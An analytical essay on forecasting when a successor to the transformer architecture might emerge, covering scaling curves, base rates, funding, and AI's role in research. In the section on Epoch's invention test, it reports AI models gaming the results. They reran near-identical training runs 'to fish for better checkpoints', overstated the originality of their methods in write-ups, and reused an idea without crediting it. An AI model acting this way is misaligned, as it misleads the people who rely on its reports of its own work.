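The main attraction of diffusion language models is speed. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) describes a Google model that drafts 256 tokens at once and writes up to four times as fast as a conventional model on a single graphics processor. Its answers are worse than those of the standard Gemma 4, which Google still recommends when quality matters most. The speed advantage also shrinks in a data centre, where a conventional model can make full use of the chips by serving many people at once.

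The strongest diffusion model of 2026 is probably Mercury 3, which the start-up Inception released in October. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 generates 1,068 tokens per second and scores at least as well as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are among OpenAI's and Anthropic's faster, cheaper models. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, places it level with the two companies' low and middle tiers, so it is a commercial product but not a frontier model.

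### Four more ambitious proposals

Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, changes what a model predicts. A language model predicts the exact next token, and a video model trained the same way would have to predict the movement of every leaf on a tree. JEPA converts its input into a list of numbers that describes it, then predicts the description of a missing or future part. This description can leave out unpredictable detail. If the model can also predict how an action would change the description, a robot can use it as a world model to plan. In the best-known result, from June 2025, Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories. JEPA models have not yet competed with the leading language models at mathematics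 or programming.

Continual learning would let a model's weights keep changing after release. The main difficulty is that new training tends to overwrite the weights behind older skills. The agents that did well in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest avoided this problem by keeping their weights fixed and writing notes to files. Gated DeltaNet layers come a little closer to continual learning because each token updates their memory by a rule that resembles a training step, but the memory starts empty with every new text.

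Rich Sutton and David Silver, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, not from human writing. The clearest success of this approach is still DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from the rules and from games against itself. Games have exact rules and a definite winner, and nobody has yet shown that a general-purpose assistant could learn from scratch in the same way. Leading models learn from experience during reinforcement learning, but only after pretraining on human text.

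Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules. Their best results in 2026 were in mathematics, where a language model writes a proof and Lean, a program that applies fixed logical rules, checks every step. Genewein and colleagues mention a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the speed advantage of quantum computers, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI's models, many with Lean proofs. Supporters of symbolic AI can fairly claim some of the credit, but a pretrained transformer still came up with the proofs.

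Few of the six candidates would count as a paradigm shift under the criteria proposed earlier, which class hybrids and most text diffusion models as extensions. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer pretrained on stored video, so the question might still resolve as "no" even if LeCun's approach succeeded completely. A pure state-space model, or a system that learned from experience from the start, would clearly count. A forecaster who considers JEPA a new paradigm should add a criterion about the training objective and then give a higher probability.

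### Curves that cross

The strongest sign of a replacement would be a new method whose error falls faster than the transformer's as both receive the same increases in computation. Such a method could easily look worse at first. Suppose that the errors of two methods follow these scaling laws, where C is the computation in some convenient unit:

incumbent's error = 2.0 × C^(−0.05)

challenger's error = 2.4 × C^(−0.06)

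The challenger starts with a 20% higher error but improves faster. The errors are equal when C^0.01 = 2.4/2.0 = 1.2, so C = 1.2^100, or about 8 × 10^7.

| Computation C | Incumbent's error | Challenger's error | Computation the incumbent needs to match the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 0.16 × C |
| 10^6 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.41 × C |
| 10^8 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 1.04 × C |
| 10^10 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 2.6 × C |
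| 10^12 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 6.6 × C |

A small laboratory testing both methods at C = 10^4 would find that the challenger needed six times as much computation as the incumbent for the same result, and would probably drop it. The challenger becomes more efficient only when the test is nearly ten thousand times as large, and at 10^12 the incumbent needs more than six times as much computation as the challenger.

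Researchers could try to avoid the large test by measuring both exponents with small models and extrapolating the curves, but the crossing point is extremely sensitive to the exponents. If the challenger's exponent were 0.058 instead of 0.060, the curves would cross at about 8 × 10^9, nearly a hundred times further out. If it were 0.062, they would cross at about 4 × 10^6. Small experiments can rarely measure an exponent that precisely, so a company would have to risk paying for the large test to find out where the curves cross.

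### How the transformer's lead grew

The transformer's advantage was much larger at scale than in small tests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 29 million weights and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, with up to about 20 million. They tuned the learning rate for each size, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the losses, and fitted a scaling law to the best results of each type.

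The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the ratio was about 77 at 2017 computing budgets. They extend the curves to a typical 2023 budget, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and get a ratio of 352 for an early version of the transformer. Anyone who judged the transformer by their smallest comparison would have seen less than a fortieth of that advantage.

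Gundlach and colleagues also undid four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, including changes to how it represents each token's position. This made the model less efficient but barely altered the slope of its scaling law. A steeper slope may therefore distinguish a new paradigm from an extension of the old one, though one historical transition is weak evidence for a general rule.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave a much lower estimate. It compared 103 published transformers with 127 other models and put the transformer's advantage at about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. It used a single multiplier, which cannot capture an advantage that grows with scale, and this may explain part of the difference. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in efficiency to many small changes, but in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction,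 the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains at 2023 budgets, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that reconstruction is right, progress depends more on rare changes of architecture, and the next one could matter more than the recent record of steady improvement suggests.

The figure of 352 is uncertain because it extends results from very small models across several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Any test of a new method against the transformer has the same problem, since researchers have had nine years to tune the transformer. The transformer was ahead even at the smallest scale they report, so their experiments do not show curves that cross. They warn, however, that some methods might perform worse in small tests and better in large ones, and that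 limits on computation would make such methods hard to discover.

### Scaling curves for today's challengers

Hybrids have the best published curves of the current candidates, but their advantage looks like that of an extension. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models with up to about a billion weights under matched conditions. They then fitted the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, which has separate terms for model size and data. The exponents of the three types were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient of the data term was 94.9 for transformers and 83.7 for hybrids. To shrink that term to the same size, a transformer therefore needs

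(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens as a hybrid. A saving of that size is worth a great deal of money, but in this fit it does not grow with scale.

When Merrill and colleagues let the exponents vary, the projected saving rose from 1.3 times at a billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion. However, their 95% interval for the difference in loss at 10^22 operations includes zero. Similarly, *Every Attention Matters* (2025), which tested a different hybrid, reports that models mixing linear and standard attention consistently outperformed models with standard attention alone. Seven linear layers for each standard one worked well at large budgets.

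The purely recurrent models are more interesting to a forecaster than the hybrids, because they keep the added recurrence but remove attention, the core of the transformer. At a billion weights, such a model needed about 1.2 times as many tokens as a transformer to reach the same loss. At 70 billion, the transformer is projected to need 1.7 times as many tokens as the recurrent model, which would make the saving nearly as large as the hybrid's. If the projection is right, recurrent models overtake transformers somewhere between those sizes, and attention does little to lower the loss of a large hybrid.

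Published loss curves call for caution. At 7 billion weights or more, Merrill and colleagues checked their predictions only for transformers and hybrids. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide failures on lookup tasks that a fixed memory cannot handle. A purely recurrent model with 70 billion weights that matched a transformer on long-document retrieval would be a much stronger sign of a replacement than any loss curve published so far.

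A widely cited study found that text diffusion models needed 16 times as much training computation as ordinary language models to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this. The older method had scored diffusion models as if they filled in tokens in random order, which they do not do in practice. Scoring the same trained models in the order they do use reduced the multiple from 17.8 to 12.8. Generating text in blocks of four tokens and using a more efficient design reduced it to 3.0. Forecasters should therefore check whether a test puts a new method at a disadvantage, since researchers may have designed it with the incumbent in mind.

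Scale alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues' fitted laws are 40.95 × C^(−0.0618) for ordinary models and 57.87 × C^(−0.0659) for the basic diffusion model. The curves cross at around 10^36 or 10^37 operations, millions of times more than any training run now in prospect would use. The exponents are so similar that the exact crossing point is unreliable. On this evidence, developers might adopt diffusion for its speed, but not for learning more from the same computation.

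One type of diffusion model might do better. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared models that fill in blanks with models that repair text in which some tokens have been replaced at random. The repair models scaled better, particularly when data was scarcer than computation, and the paper suggests that they could eventually outperform ordinary models. It fitted its scaling curves to models with at most 570 million weights, though a model with 10 billion weights matched the prediction. The paper relied on earlier work for its comparison with ordinary models, but the result still matters to anyone who expects developers to run out of text.

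### Adoption by leading laboratories

The next best sign is a company adopting a new method for its largest training run. The company has usually fitted scaling curves first, which outsiders cannot see, so its choice is indirect evidence about them.

Chinese companies publish enough about their designs for outsiders to see how they change. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* reports that every major Chinese laboratory had its own approach to attention. Qwen had moved to hybrids, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a rival model, GLM-5, used a compressed form of full attention. Moonshot then built K3 with recurrent layers. This is stronger evidence than a start-up's enthusiasm, because Moonshot already had a competitive model without them. Moonshot says that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that gain also reflects better data, changes to the mixture of experts and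 other improvements.

If hybrids are leading to a replacement, the share of layers that use full attention should keep falling towards zero, but so far it has not. Jamba, released in 2024, already used attention in one layer out of eight. The two models in *Every Attention Matters* used it in one out of eight and one out of five, and Qwen3.5 uses it in one out of four. Developers seem to have found that a little attention is worth keeping, as one would expect if recurrent layers cannot look up details reliably. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their best models for outsiders to calculate the same share.

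### Money and researchers

Famous researchers have raised large sums to pursue alternatives. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion to develop world models. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. It raised $1 billion that year and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. World Labs, which the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li co-founded, raised $230 million in 2024 and $1 billion in February 2026.

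These sums total a little over $5 billion, at most a few per cent of the hundreds of billions that companies are spending on infrastructure for current systems. Not all of the $5 billion funds alternatives to the transformer. Safe Superintelligence has not disclosed its method, and World Labs makes models of three-dimensional scenes, which need not replace language models.

The same is true of smaller companies that advertise a new architecture. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, reports that the start-up Subquadratic launched in May with $29 million. Its Savant model accepts 4 million tokens, four times as many as the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Sparse attention makes this possible by calculating only some of the relationships between tokens. Savant therefore extends the transformer, although the company claims to take a different approach.

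Investors can back a new method without thinking it is likely to succeed. If success would create a company worth $1 trillion, a valuation of $32 billion breaks even at a probability of about 3%, ignoring delay and later fundraising. A large investment therefore shows that some wealthy people consider a shift possible, which few forecasters would deny. LeCun and Sutskever have both given dates for major advances, but a founder's forecast helps to raise money, so the forecast and the investment are not independent evidence.

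Job changes among less famous people might be more informative. The engineers who manage a company's largest training runs know which alternatives it has tried and how well they scaled. If many of these engineers left within a year or two to work on the same rival method, they would probably be acting on results that outsiders had not seen. Forecasters could count such moves using public career profiles, though higher pay or a dispute with management could produce the same pattern.

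### Counting papers

A count of papers covers far more people than a list of prominent departures, but it usually shows a shift only after the shift has begun. Hao's 2019 study of 16,625 papers, which suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end, illustrates this difficulty. Hao found a move to machine learning around 2000, then the growth of neural networks, and finally a surge in reinforcement learning.

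None of the three pointed to an early end for deep learning. That forecast came from a longer pattern, most of which predated the data. In that pattern, a different technique prevailed each decade. Hao acknowledged that the archive went back only to 1993 and contained a fraction of the field's work. A more important gap was that Hao's team counted only papers filed under "artificial intelligence". Vaswani and colleagues had filed the transformer paper under "computation and language", so the 16,625 abstracts did not include the most important paper of the period.

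Less than three weeks after Hao's article appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer that could write several coherent paragraphs. Reinforcement learning became as important as its growth in 2018 suggested, but as a way of training transformers further. A rising count can show that researchers find a topic promising, but it can't show whether the topic will replace the main method or become part of it.

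Paper counts also lag behind the events that cause them. By the time neural networks pulled away from rival methods in Hao's data, specialists had already heard about AlexNet's 2012 victory. Forecasters also have to know which words to count. In 2016 nobody tracking AI would have searched for "transformer", because the word still referred to electrical equipment. Software can find new clusters of terms without a list, but only after enough people have written about the same thing.

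### Counting citations

Citations can show whether a paper displaced earlier work or built on it. The usual measure is the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups. Some cite the new paper but none of the works in its bibliography (a papers), some cite both (b papers), and some cite only the older works (c papers). The index is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

and runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point and stopped citing what came before it. When Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to tens of millions of papers in 2023, Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix scored 0.62.

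The index is a late signal because citations have to accumulate first. Park and colleagues measured it five years after a paper's publication. For the transformer, that would have been 2022, when the architecture was already close to dominating language research and ChatGPT was about to be released.

An earlier reading of the index could have been misleading. The first people to use a new method usually compare it with the old one and cite both. If, a year after a breakthrough, 10 papers cite only the new work, 60 cite both, and 30 cite only the older work, the index is (10 − 60)/100 = −0.5, which would suggest that the new work merely consolidated existing knowledge. Some years later the numbers might be 60, 20 and 20, giving a score of 0.4. The score rises as researchers stop citing the older work, which generally happens after the new method has replaced the old one. The score could take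 much longer to rise for a premature discovery, which readers cannot yet connect to what they know.

Citation measures are therefore of little use for spotting the next paradigm, but they could improve the base rate of past paradigm changes. Forecasters disagree about whether the transformer was as large a change as deep learning, and whether expert systems count as a paradigm change at all. Citations would at least give them a common measure of how completely each change displaced earlier work, although the latest changes would score too high because AI papers cite mostly recent work.

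## How AI systems that do research change the estimate

The base rates so far measure time in years, which treats a year of AI research in 2026 as equal to a year in 2017. But many more people now work on AI, and AI systems do a growing share of the research. This could bring the next paradigm sooner, or delay it if systems built on the transformer are mainly good at improving the transformer.

### Counting effort instead of years

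Suppose the chance of a shift depends on how much research has taken place since the last one. Lindy's law then applies to effort, so the transformer has an even chance of surviving as much further research as it has already survived. If effort grows continuously at a rate g, the total after a years is

E(a) = (e^(ga) − 1) / g

where one unit is a year of research at the starting level. The chance of a shift within the next t years is

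P = 1 − E(a) / E(a + t)

If research effort has grown by 20% a year since 2017, the nine years to 2026 contain 25.2 units of research, where one unit is a year of research at the 2017 rate. The median comes after another 25.2 units. Yearly effort is now six times its 2017 level and still rising, so that takes 3.0 years instead of the nine it would take at constant effort. The 25% point needs a third as much research and comes after 1.2 years instead of three.

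The 20% is only an illustration, and the results change a great deal with the growth rate.

| Yearly growth in effort | 25% chance of a shift within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain Lindy's law) | 3.0 years | 9.0 years | 27 years |
| 10% | 1.8 years | 4.7 years | 10.2 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 3.0 years | 6.3 years |
| 30% | 0.9 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

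The last column changes most. Plain Lindy's law gives a 25% chance that the transformer goes unmatched for more than 27 years, but 20% growth reduces that figure to about six years. When growth is fast, the transformer's age hardly affects the estimate, and the median is roughly the time it takes total effort to double.

A forecaster also has to decide what counts as effort. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. If computation is the right measure, the median wait is only six months. The transformer's history is strong evidence against this. In 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the same calculation would have given it about one chance in 87,000 of lasting until 2026. It would have had a 4% chance with 20% annual growth in effort, and an 11% chance under plain Lindy's law. One case can't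 show whether 4% or 11% is nearer the truth, but it does rule out fourfold annual growth in effort.

Older paradigm shifts were also spaced more evenly in years than in research effort. On Dhar's list, about 20 years separate expert systems from statistical learning, and about 22 more separate statistical learning from deep learning. If effort had grown by 20% a year throughout, the second interval would have contained about 80 times as much research as the first, and even at 5% it would have contained three times as much. So either effort grew very slowly in those decades, or the later shift was much harder.

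Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that the two tendencies usually cancel out. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, but successful fields also attract more researchers, so the time between advances stays about the same. That would justify counting in years. Alexander still expects the next shift to come sooner than Lindy's law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems will add to that number. A compromise is to assume that rising difficulty cancels half of the growth in effort. Growth of 20% then has the effect of 10%, and the median wait is 4.7 years.

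These are all dates for invention, not dominance.

### How much research AI adds

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speedup to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

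Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require researchers' output to much more than double. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, which is four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

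Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR credits AI with too much. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

With ten times the labour and no additional computing power, progress would be 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast. But a company whose researchers became that productive would have good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the speedup falls below half. This affects how much of the speedup is attributed to AI more than it affects the forecast date, since additional experiments could help researchers find a successor whether or not AI prompted them.

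If AI had suddenly doubled effective research effort in 2026, and effort then kept growing 20% a year, the median wait would fall from 3.0 years to 1.7. It would fall to 1.1 years with 3.5 times the effort, and to five months with ten times. The five-month figure is hardly believable, because one large training run can take months. The other two hold only if work on new paradigms speeds up as much as work on the current one, which METR did not measure.

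A smaller experiment tested AI on the kind of task where it helps most. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them about 1.8 times as fast. Participants could time the program to see immediately whether each change had worked, but researchers looking for a new paradigm rarely get such quick and reliable feedback.

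### Can AI systems invent a new method?

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI models can invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for the stage after pretraining, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

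Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's figure would have been 35% on a generous count, but its method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models presented their methods as more original and useful than they were.

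Newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 also tried the method, but stopped after several experiments went badly. Even these models did not match the original result. So part of the difficulty is making a good idea work, which matters for any rival that at first performs worse than the transformer. The human method also only extends the current paradigm, and a full replacement would presumably be harder to invent.

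In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of research skills. They gave agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

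The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the agents chose poorly among ideas. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, but the agents rejected them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

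Dropping ideas after a few poor results would be especially harmful in a search for the next paradigm, because an AI agent that did this would abandon an alternative that outperforms the transformer only at large scale.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and found nearly all the same failures. They also found that AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. A possible remedy is to train agents on the reviewers' judgments, if the reviewers can tell good research from bad. Nobody knows yet whether they can, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

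### What the results in mathematics add

AI systems have been far more original in mathematics. In 2026 they found a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under an outside force. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. These results are evidence against the view that AI can make only small, obvious steps.

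The difference from the Epoch and Kirgis studies is probably how researchers know they have succeeded. Mathematicians had already stated these problems exactly, and a computer can easily check a written proof. An agent can therefore try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. In open-ended research, the agent also has to decide what to ask and when the evidence is good enough.

The goal of finding a better architecture is easy to state, for example as a lower loss for the same computation, and a program can measure the result. But this measurement is less conclusive than checking a mathematical proof, because an architecture that scores well in a small model may not do so in a large one. AI systems' successes in mathematics are therefore a reason to expect many more promising small-scale results, but not an equally large increase in methods that work at full scale.

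### The case that AI will entrench the transformer

Jeannot, a computer scientist, argues that AI-driven research could produce many small results while making paradigm shifts rarer. Developers optimize AI systems to work within existing frameworks, and the systems learn from what researchers have already written. If the same models propose ideas, run the experiments and judge the results, every stage has the same blind spots, and no independent check would catch an error. Questions outside the main programme also become harder to fund. Jeannot doubts that a system trained on everything known in 1905 could have discovered special relativity, because Einstein had to abandon accepted ideas about space and time rather than recombine them.

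Research by agents so far partly fits this description. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) compares the output of its own agents to Kuhn's normal science, "small, sound steps that extend known results". In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers, which AI reviewers rated low on novelty and generality. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that a recombination of old ideas can still be new, and that people can check its novelty without knowing who produced it. The transformer, for example, was largely a new combination of existing parts.

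AI could also entrench the transformer by improving it too quickly for a rival architecture to catch up. Suppose a rival needs only a tenth of the computation that today's transformers need to get the same result, but developers would take two years to make it work at full scale. If transformers become three times as efficient every year, they will be nine times as efficient by then, and the rival will still be slightly ahead. If AI doubles the pace of improvement, transformers will be 81 times as efficient, and the rival will need about eight times as much computation as they do. But this assumes that AI helps only the transformer. If AI also halved the time needed to develop the rival, the rival would again be slightly ahead. Many improvements, such as better training data, would help both.

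### The reply from cheap experiments

Agents can test far more ideas than people can. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small language model's training program in two days. It kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a contest in which agents tried to train a model with 124 million weights in as few steps as possible. The winning changes were to the optimizer, the rule that uses errors to adjust the weights. All of these changes extend the dominant paradigm rather than replace it, but the agents were only asked to speed up training.

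If one in every thousand proposed rivals would really beat the transformer at full scale, a laboratory that tests 50 a year has a 5% chance of including a winner, and one that tests 700 has a 50% chance. However, if small tests reveal only one winner in ten, because the others overtake the transformer only at a larger scale, the chance of finding a winner among 700 falls to 7%. Testing more methods would also produce more false leads. If 5% of the useless methods looked good by luck, 700 tests would produce about 35 of them, and ruling them out would require larger tests. Epoch's models, which reran experiments until one gave a good result by chance, would add to the false leads.

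The additional tests also help less if they are all variations on one idea. People have some control over this, since in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* the kind of research changed with the one or two sentences that set the area. A company could tell its agents to try designs without attention. Its choice would depend on what it expects to gain, and Alexander thinks companies will avoid new paradigms as long as scaling works. Faster research could also shorten that period. If the transformer had ten years of improvement left at the old pace, it would have five at twice the pace.

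AI could thus make research narrower and still make the shift come sooner. If it multiplies total effort by 3.5 but halves the share that goes to rivals, work on rivals still grows by 75%, and the median in the 20% example falls from 3.0 years to about two. If the share instead falls to a quarter of its original level, work on rivals shrinks slightly and the median rises to 3.3 years.

Nobody has published a measurement of that share. The evidence from 2026 supports a shorter wait than plain Lindy's law gives, but not the very short waits that come from counting all of AI's help as progress towards a new paradigm. The 10% row of the table, with a median of 4.7 years to invention, is a reasonable compromise. Kirgis and colleagues say in their post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they plan to repeat their tests regularly. If the original authors began to accept the agents'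 papers, a forecaster should move to a faster row. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that computing power or the need for real-world data may still limit progress after agents overcome their current weaknesses.

### Deliberate delays

Companies may also slow down, or governments may make them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions both possibilities while arguing that AI could soon take over most of its own development. If all AI research stopped for six months, every date in the table would move back by about six months. If research ran at half its expected level for two years and then returned to trend, the median in the 20% example would move from 3.0 years to 3.7. A pause that covered only the largest training runs would mainly delay the successor's first frontier use and its rise to dominance. It would have less effect on when someone invents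 the successor, because researchers could keep testing rivals on small models.

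## Why forecasters give different dates

People who follow AI closely expect the next paradigm in anywhere from about three to 25 years, and some doubt that AI needs one. Most of them have seen the same models and read the same papers. They disagree partly about AI itself, but much of the disagreement comes from using the same term for different events.

### What they have predicted

LeCun made the boldest dated forecast in January 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist. He predicted that the current paradigm would last another three to five years, and said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use a language model as the central part of an AI system. He repeated the argument in Seoul in October 2026 but gave no date. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that can predict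 the physical world.

In November 2025, Sutskever gave a wider range of five to twenty years for a system that learns as well as a person does. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview in the online AI magazine Transformer, quotes him as saying that an "age of scaling" lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". The article also reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with some innovation. He sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

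Sam Altman expects a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. He also wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. These views are compatible, because a better architecture could be coming even if AGI doesn't require it.

Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Many readers took this as an argument for scaling language models, but Sutton thinks these models also build in human knowledge, on a huge scale, because they learn from human writing. His view is about which method will win in the end, and it doesn't imply a date.

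Several of the most explicit forecasts come from the forum LessWrong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects language models to give way to something closer to the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) wrote that this paradigm is "probably" 5 to 25 years away, but that nobody really knows. In a comment under the post, Ryan Greenblatt gave about a 65% chance that language models will be the key paradigm if AGI, or at least the full automation of AI research, comes before 2035. He counted models with a great deal of reinforcement learning on top as language models. He called his own view poorly considered, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

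In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expected someone to find a different approach "probably in 2030s, possibly tomorrow". The forum post *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) also predicts that transformers will fall short of transformative AI, but it expects a successor in only 2 to 10 years because transformers will speed up the search for one.

The largest survey on the subject covered scaling, not dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published it in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but these respondents chose to take part, and few of them worked on the largest models. They also answered before most of the gains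 from reasoning training, so their view of "current approaches" is now out of date.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Forecast | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | Language models stop being the core of AI systems |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | Probably the 2030s | Someone finds a different approach |
| Byrnes | June 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years | A brain-like paradigm arrives |
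| Greenblatt | June 2025 | 65% | Language models are the key paradigm, if AGI comes before 2035 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A system learns as well as a person |
| Alexander | May 2026 | 25% within 3 years | Someone invents an advance as large as the transformer |
| Hassabis | 2026 | About 50% | One or two big ideas are still missing |

Only LeCun's forecast is about dominance, the event that the model question proposed earlier would measure. The questions on Manifold and Metaculus do not provide another such forecast, because they resolve either by 2027 or only when AGI arrives. Genewein and colleagues call predicting true shifts "near impossible" and give no date, although they say the current paradigm may run into its natural limits by the end of the decade.

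### Byrnes's case for a different paradigm

Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain, whose outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He infers from this similarity that the whole cortex uses one general learning method. The method cannot be very complicated, because the instructions for building the brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. Evolution also changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He concludes that there is a fairly simple algorithm, which nobody has found, that can do all this.

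Second, Byrnes argues that language models lack this algorithm. They get nearly all their ability by imitating human text, which makes them competent quickly but leaves no clear way to go beyond what people already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having one around them, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not start producing it. Byrnes compares the brain's method to AlphaZero, which had to learn Go from scratch to reach human level but then surpassed it with little further effort.

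On this basis, he guesses that the new method would need a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 operations if GPT-4 is the standard. He also thinks that getting from a system that looks irrelevant to one far better than people at nearly everything might take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years, and that companies might never release an intermediate version. If he is right, forecasters who watch the five leading developers' products would not see the shift until it was over.

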